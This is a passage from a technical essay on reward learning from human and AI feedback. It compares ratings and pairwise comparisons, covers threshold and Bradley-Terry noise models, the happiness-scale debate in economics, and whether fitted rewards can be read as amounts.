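Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given very different scores to the same exchange. They called 57% of them non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no preference to report. Another 32% were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Only one case counted as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most feedback reflects no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish non-attitudes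 from constructed preferences partly by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about, so it isn't surprising that they classified every inconsistency on generic content as a non-attitude.

One objection is that a better noise model could handle inconsistent ratings. For instance, it could give greetings a larger spread of error, so that scores of 10, 50 and 100 would carry little weight. One reply is that inconsistency is not symmetric. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-average consistency gave harm ratings 13 points lower, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

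A threshold model would predict at least some of this asymmetry. An annotator with low cutpoints scores almost every harmful prompt near 100, which leaves little room for inconsistency. An annotator with higher cutpoints uses more of the scale, so their scores vary more. The consistent annotators may therefore be stricter about harm without having more genuine preferences. Removing the others would then replace the group's standard with that of its strictest members.

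These repeated judgments are all ratings, so the study doesn't directly test whether ratings and comparisons agree. It does show that some rating errors depend on wording, and a larger noise scale can't remove errors that recur with the same wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

### AI judges that contradict their own scores

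In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models score responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its comparisons for 28.0% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B's for 23.3%. The rate was higher for smaller Llama models, reaching 36.7%. These figures include pairs where only one method produced a tie. They are lower than those of Bansal and colleagues, perhaps because *TrustJudge*'s responses came from many different models and so differed more in quality.

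Wang, Song and colleagues blame the coarse scale, on which two responses of different quality can both get a 4. To test this, they had the judges score from 1 to 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Conflicts fell to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama 70B, so the coarse scale explained some of the conflicts but not most of them. These figures may still overstate how often ratings and comparisons favour opposite responses. Averaged scores are almost never equal, so nearly every tie in the comparisons now counts as a conflict.

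*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides better evidence that ties hide a shared preference. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. GPT-5 also compared 7,000 pairs directly. In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores tied although a reference measure of quality favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these tied pairs, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time.

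Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected the repeated judgments that most studies lack. Two small OpenAI models each made 50 comparisons for each of 29 tasks and scored every response 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of comparisons differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. The average gap between two responses' scores was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan finds it paradoxical that the models pick winners when their scores differ so little.

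However, the scores averaged about 9.3 out of 10, and this pattern would be expected near the top of a scale even if ratings and comparisons reflect the same reward. With the cutpoints from the worked example, responses with rewards of 5 and 6 have average ratings of 4.90 and 4.96, yet the better one wins 73% of comparisons. Yagubyan's data could be used to check more directly whether the response that wins most of a task's comparisons also has the higher average score.

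Repeating a question is of limited use with an AI judge set to give its most likely answer, because it will give nearly the same answer each time, including any mistakes. Yagubyan also found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. An AI judge needs different instructions for scoring and for comparing, so some of the conflict between its scores and comparisons may come from wording.

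### What cutpoints and noise scales can't absorb

A joint model with separate noise scales can explain most of the conflicts above. Wide categories or noisy ratings produce ties where comparisons produce winners. Noise in either ratings or comparisons produces some opposite winners, and a difference in noise between the two makes one kind of contradiction more common than the other. Cutpoints explain why average ratings barely differ near the ends of the scale. They can also account for some effects of context. When Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum changed the mix of good and bad gambles that people saw, the ratings and prices shifted, but the order of the gambles hardly changed. The order did change when people were asked for prices instead of ratings.

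No choice of noise scales and fixed cutpoints can explain a majority reversal, in which most comparisons favour A while ratings favour B. The response with the higher reward r must have the higher average rating in the long run, because both responses share the same cutpoints and noise scale. The Bradley-Terry model also makes that response the more likely winner of a comparison, whatever the value of τ.

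The prominence effect could cause such a reversal. Suppose response C is 2 units more accurate than response D but 3 units less friendly. When people compare the two, accuracy has a weight of 0.68 and friendliness 0.32, so C is ahead by 0.4 and wins 60% of comparisons. When people rate them, accuracy has a weight of 0.52 and friendliness 0.48, so D is ahead by 0.4. The preferred response changes even though accuracy has the larger weight in both modes. If both kinds of data had equal influence, a joint model would give C and D about the same reward, which would fit neither mode even with more data.

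A majority reversal can occur even when both modes express the same preferences. Suppose 60% of people would give A a 4 and B a 3, while the other 40% would give A a 1 and B a 5. Most people prefer A, but B has the higher average rating (3.8 versus 2.8). Each person is consistent across the two modes, and the reversal comes from combining people who disagree. A reversal can also occur if people's impressions of one response vary much more than their impressions of the other. A fair test therefore needs the same people to judge in both modes.

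### Testing for a shared reward

A developer could test whether ratings and comparisons reflect the same reward by having each person rate and compare the same responses in separate sessions. Some judgments should be repeated, and the order of the sessions and of the responses in each pair should be random. The sessions should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated two responses just before comparing them, so the close agreement between their ratings and preferences is weak evidence for a shared reward.

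The simplest analysis estimates each pair's reward difference twice from comparisons and twice from ratings, with new judgments each time. The rating estimates should come from a threshold model rather than from average ratings. Suppose the two sets of comparison estimates correlate at 0.8 and the two sets of rating estimates at 0.6. If the underlying rewards are the same, comparison and rating estimates should correlate at about √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.69. A correlation of 0.50 would suggest that the underlying rewards correlate at only about 0.72.

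With a reward model, one can compare a shared reward with a reward that differs between modes. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) separates how closely each judge follows a common ranking from systematic disagreement with it. The same idea works for feedback modes if a second function, d, represents what ratings reward and comparisons don't. The joint model's formula for comparisons stays the same, and the one for ratings becomes

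P(y ≤ k) = F((ψₖ − r − d)/s).

The shared-reward model sets d to 0 for every response. Making d the same nonzero value for every response would have the same effect as shifting the cutpoints, and making it proportional to r would have the same effect as changing s and rescaling the cutpoints. Only other patterns in d are evidence of a different preference, so training should penalise d to keep it small unless a larger d is needed to fit the data.

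The model with d is more flexible and will always fit its training data at least as well as the simpler model, so the two should be compared on new judgments. The responses being judged should be absent from both models' training data, because a network can memorise a mode's judgments of particular responses. If the reward is shared, the simpler model should predict the new judgments at least as well, and adding ratings to its training data should improve its predictions of comparisons. If adding ratings makes those predictions consistently worse, the modes probably differ.

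Detecting a difference would take about 400 new comparisons of pairs like C and D. A model given C's true lead in comparisons predicts that C will win 60% of the time, while the shared-reward model predicts 50%, so the first model's average loss is only 0.02 lower per comparison. Over 400 comparisons, the expected total gain would be about twice its standard error. Pairs like C and D, where one response is better on the most important attribute and the other is better on something else, are the most useful because the prominence effect predicts which way each mode will lean. Pairs where one response is better in every respect would provide almost no information.

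The test also needs a control, which a developer could create by randomly splitting the comparisons into two groups and fitting the model with d as if the groups came from different modes. Any improvement in predicting new judgments would be a false alarm, and a real difference between modes should produce a clearly larger improvement. For AI judges, the control should use several wordings of the instructions within each mode, to check whether ratings and comparisons differ by more than two wordings of the same request do.

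If ratings and comparisons follow different rewards, the developer must decide which reward to train on. The choice depends on why annotators' judgments matter, as Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. If annotators stand in for the designers, the designers can check whether ratings or comparisons better match their own judgments. If annotators provide evidence about facts, the developer can test which is more accurate on questions with known answers. If annotators have the authority to decide how the system should behave, neither check can settle the choice.

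## Can the fitted rewards be read as amounts?

Whichever reward a developer trains on, the reward model outputs numbers such as 0.8 and 2.0, and policy training treats the gap of 1.2 as an amount. This is because training maximises average reward, as Liu and colleagues describe, and an average depends on the spacing of rewards as well as their order.

Suppose a prompt has a poor, a fair and an excellent response, with rewards of 0, 1.2 and 2. One policy always gives the fair response, so its average reward is 1.2. A second policy gives the excellent response half the time and the poor one otherwise, so its average is 1.0. If we replace each reward r with e^r, the rewards become 1, 3.3 and 7.4. Their order is the same, but the second policy now has the higher average, 4.2 compared with 3.3.

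A policy trained only to maximize reward would always give the excellent response on either scale. The spacing between rewards matters when training also penalizes the policy for straying from the starting model, as it usually does. According to a formula in Kallus (2025), *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, their probabilities become 9%, 28% and 63%. Lowering the fair response's reward from 1.2 to 0.4 keeps the order but changes the probabilities to 10%, 15% and 75%.

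Training also sacrifices performance on some prompts to improve it on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 test examples while training a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much the responses to each prompt improve or worsen.

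### Where the spacing comes from

A threshold model infers the distances between rewards from how often raters agree. The next table starts from the share of raters who give each of five responses a 4 or better. It shows the rewards that each of three error distributions implies when the first response is fixed at 0 and the second at 1.

| Rated 4 or 5 | Logistic errors | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
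|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 3 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 98% | 4 | 3.4 | 19.9 |

The order is the same in every column. Moving from 95% to 98% raises the fitted reward by 1 unit with logistic errors, 0.7 with normal errors and over 12 with Cauchy errors. Data from several cutpoints limit the choice of error distribution somewhat, because one curve has to fit the shares at all of them. But policy training pushes responses towards the top of the scale, where nearly everyone gives a 5 and the differences between fitted rewards depend mostly on the assumed tail.

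The model also assumes that errors are equally large all along the scale. Even if this is true, replacing every impression and cutpoint x with e^x changes no ratings, because an impression above a cutpoint stays above it. On the new scale, however, an error that used to be 0.5 raises the impression of a response at 1 by 0.65 and that of a response at 7.4 by 4.8. The new scale is incompatible with the ordered logit only because its errors are unequal. Ratings contain no separate evidence that improvements should be added up on the scale with equal errors.

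### The happiness debate

Economists have argued about this problem for surveys that ask people how happy they are. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, ask when such answers are enough to tell which of two groups is happier on average. Without an assumption about how happiness is distributed, we can tell from a three-point scale only if nobody in the happier group chooses the bottom category and nobody in the other group chooses the top one, and even that is not sufficient.

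Assuming normal distributions helps only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose group 1 has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and group 2 has μ₂ and σ₂. If happiness h is replaced by e^(ch), the mean of group 1 becomes

exp(cμ₁ + c²σ₁²/2),

which rises with the spread as well as with the original mean. The transformation −e^(−ch) also preserves order, but it penalises spread. When the spreads differ, one of these two transformations reverses the ranking once c exceeds

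|2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²)|.

The two responses in the first section, with means of 4.5 and 5.0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, are an example. The second has the higher mean on the original scale, but the lower mean under −e^(−ch) when c is above 0.27. The change needed to reverse the order is mild. By the measure Bond and Lang use, it would skew the second response's impressions less than half as much as incomes in the United States are skewed.

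A companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (Bond and Lang, 2018), re-examines nine well-known findings and shows that all of them can be reversed. One is that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. An ordered probit with a free spread shows mean happiness falling slightly as national income rises, while the spread also shrinks. Under −e^(−ch), the relation turns positive at a c of about 0.68 but isn't significant at the 5% level until c reaches 2.25. Removing the original finding therefore takes a much smaller c than establishing the opposite one.

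#### Replies from economists

*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) suggests ranking groups by their medians, since an increasing transformation never changes which median is higher. This works for single responses, because r is the median impression whenever errors are symmetric. But it is a poor way to rank policies, because a policy that gives dangerous advice 10% of the time can have the same median as one that never does.

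Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that people use response scales in a roughly linear way, which makes many of the required transformations implausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how far from linear people are. Their index C compares the variance of the gaps between categories with the largest variance possible:

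C = √(variance of the gaps / maximum variance).

C is 0 for equal gaps and 1 if the whole scale collapses into a single jump. They questioned 1,268 people in Britain and estimated C in four ways. In one, they compared people's ratings of their own height, from 0 to 10, with their height in centimetres. In another, they told half the sample to treat the life-satisfaction scale as linear and looked at how the answers shifted. The estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, but the four methods differed in which parts of the scale they found to be wider.

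They then reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. A transformation with C below 0.15 could reverse the sign of about 20% of the results, and allowing any increasing transformation raised this to about 60%. These figures are lower than Bond and Lang's partly because they depend on the assumption that differences within categories don't outweigh differences between them. A C of 0.15 is also not negligible, since on an 11-point scale it permits one step to be 2.8 times as wide as each of the others.

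Relative sizes were much less robust than signs. The estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could vary tenfold within the same limit. This is a concern for reward learning, because policy training depends on how much accuracy is worth how much friendliness.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used response times as extra data. People answer faster when their feelings are far from the cutpoint, so among those who answer "happy", the quickest are probably the happiest. They confirmed this in a survey of about 8,000 people. On questions with two answers, the response times supported the conclusions of standard models for attitudes to risk and for satisfaction with work and social life, but often not for patience. The method doesn't work for middle categories, because moving away from one cutpoint means moving towards another. It would therefore suit thumbs-up buttons better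 than five-point ratings. A chatbot developer would also have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading, which is much harder for a long answer than for a one-line survey question.

### Which parts carry over to policies?

Bond and Lang compare populations of people. In reward learning, the populations are the sets of responses that policies produce. Comparing single responses is safer, because their averages stay in the right order on any increasing scale when their errors are equally spread. Two policies will rarely have equally spread rewards, so their ranking by average reward can depend on the scale even when the reward model orders every response correctly.

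Kaiser and Lepinteur's test for whether a sign can be reversed has a simple version here, which compares the share of each policy's responses above each possible reward level. If one policy has the larger share at every level, it has the higher average on every increasing scale. Neither the careful nor the bold policy does, since the careful one more often gives a response better than the poor one, and the bold one more often gives a response better than the fair one.

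Unlike an economist working with old surveys, a developer can ask people something else. The developer's disadvantage is that a policy will move towards whatever the assumed spacing rewards most, whereas nobody optimises a population to score well on a happiness survey.

### Comparisons need an assumption too

Switching from ratings to comparisons doesn't remove the problem, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic errors. The table of error distributions above applies unchanged if we read the first column as the share of people who prefer each response to a fixed opponent.

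Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two items are. A person who never errs reveals only the order, which Skalse and colleagues show is not enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a method that fits the reward to noiseless preferences by linear programming. Such a method avoids the logistic assumption but gives up the information about distance that the assumption supplied.

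How often raters pick the worse answer is an odd measure of how much the difference between two answers matters. Whitfill and Slocum contrast two pairs of answers on which almost everyone agrees. In one pair, the worse answer has an obvious spelling error, and in the other it contains dangerous medical advice. Bradley-Terry gives both pairs about the same large reward difference.

#### Can comparisons reveal the error distribution?

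Kallus shows that comparisons can determine the spacing without any assumption about the shape of the errors, provided that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the reward difference. This works because reward differences add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two gaps are equal and the gap between A and C is twice as large, whatever the error distribution. The share who prefer A to C can then be used to test the distribution, since it should be 88% with logistic errors, 89% with normal errors and 84% with Cauchy errors.

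More generally, any rescaling m that fits the same data must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and an increasing function with this property can only multiply by a constant. The proof needs at least three responses per prompt and a rich range of differences, so it doesn't apply to HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt. In the example, distinguishing logistic from Cauchy errors would take several hundred comparisons of A with C, and distinguishing logistic from normal errors would take about 4,000.

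The remaining assumption is that a given reward difference is equally easy to see everywhere. The spelling error violates this assumption because it is easy to notice but matters little. Kallus's result also allows each prompt its own constant but requires the same error curve for all prompts. If people judge cooking questions more reliably than legal ones, the method will exaggerate the reward gaps between recipes.

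### If ratings and comparisons give the same spacing

A developer could fit one reward model to ratings and another to comparisons, then plot the two sets of rewards against each other. A straight line would be some evidence that the rewards can be read as amounts. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship for compressed videos. The joint model can't provide such evidence because it assumes a single reward from the start.

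Agreement between the two scales rules out distortions that affect only one feedback mode, such as a ceiling on ratings that the model handles badly, but not distortions that both modes share. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution in both modes and the developer assumes they are logistic, a true distance of 7.5 will look like 3 in both, and the scales will still agree closely.

Ratings and comparisons can agree perfectly without measuring value. Suppose people's impressions are r plus an equal error, but the value of a response, in the sense that matters for averaging, is e^r. Ratings and comparisons both depend only on impressions, so with the right error distribution, both will recover r rather than e^r. Their agreement is evidence that they share a scale of impressions, but evidence that this scale measures value has to come from decisions in which the size of a difference affects the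 answer.

### Checks on a fitted scale

The easiest check is to refit the model with other error distributions and see whether the policies' ranking changes. If it does, one can compare how well the distributions predict new judgments, although logistic and normal errors will often predict almost equally well. In that case, it makes sense to distrust any policy whose lead depends on which distribution is used.

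Unequal noise requires an extra output from the network. In place of a single s, the model uses a noise scale s(x) that varies with the response x:

P(y ≤ k) = F((ψₖ − r(x))/s(x)).

Bond and Lang's probit makes the logarithm of the spread depend on a person's characteristics in the same way. With two categories, a response's ratings can't separate r from s(x). Three categories are just enough to fit both, and four or more leave degrees of freedom to test the fit.

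Comparing predicted and observed rating frequencies can show where the assumption of equal noise fails. The ordered logit predicted that response A, with a reward of 0.8, would get a 1 from 6% of raters, a 3 from 34% and a 5 from 15%. If the true spread is twice as large, the shares are 20%, 18% and 30%. No single r reproduces that pattern with the standard spread, so a developer who groups responses by predicted reward, topic and length would see more 1s and 5s than the model predicts in some groups. This check can reveal a wrong error model, but it can't confirm that the rewards are amounts, because stretching the impressions and cutpoints together leaves every frequency unchanged.

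Another useful check is to find the smallest stretch of the scale that reverses a decision, as Kaiser and Lepinteur do for survey results. If the poor and excellent responses stay at 0 and 2, the careful policy loses its lead once the fair response drops from 1.2 to below 1.0, so that lead is hardly a reason to prefer it.

### Asking for amounts directly

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They begin with an impossibility theorem. Suppose two chatbots differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers would produce identical comparison data but want different chatbots, so no algorithm that uses only those data can satisfy both.

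Five annotators gave amounts for over 25,000 pairs, which by their own account took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. The reward model, or the chatbot itself in a variant of DPO, then learns to make each reward difference match the stated payment w:

loss = Σ (r(B) − r(A) − w)².

The most direct test used sets of three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge which of two chatbots was better overall. In 401 cases, training on payments favoured the annotator's preferred chatbot 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on payments agreed with the annotator in 92% of those. This is good evidence that the stated amounts provide information about trade-offs that you can't get from knowing only which response won.

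Full-scale training gave smaller gains. The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without). Weighting each case by the stated payment widened the gap (56.7% against 52.8%), but DPO did better on questions of style. On Arena-Hard, which measures wins against GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, but both chatbots were weak.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict Bradley-Terry because the distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This doesn't follow, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic errors in judging a given pair, while their chart pools payments for thousands of different pairs, whose true differences could have any distribution.

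#### Difficulties with payments

Annotators did not have to pay the amounts they named, and may not have been willing to. The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to an annotator however many they have already spent. To make annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which is similar to the per-rater straight lines in PEBS but cruder. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but it also removes real differences in stakes. If one annotator gets most of the medical questions, the division shrinks payments that should be large. The experiments on gambles also found that people who name prices can rank options differently from people who choose between them, so stated payments may introduce their own bias.

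The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it is narrower than the paper's claim that no method relying only on ordinal comparisons can work. People can also choose between gambles, and Skalse and colleagues show that such choices determine the value of whole courses of behaviour, up to the choice of zero point and unit. A developer could offer a rater either the fair response for certain, or a chance p of the excellent response and otherwise the poor one. If the rater is indifferent when p is 60%, the fair response lies 60% of the way from poor to excellent, or at 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 2. The rater only makes choices, but these reveal the spacing between responses that is needed for averaging. Each number would take several such questions, though, and a rater who dislikes risk for its own sake would place the fair response too high for a developer who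 cares only about the average.
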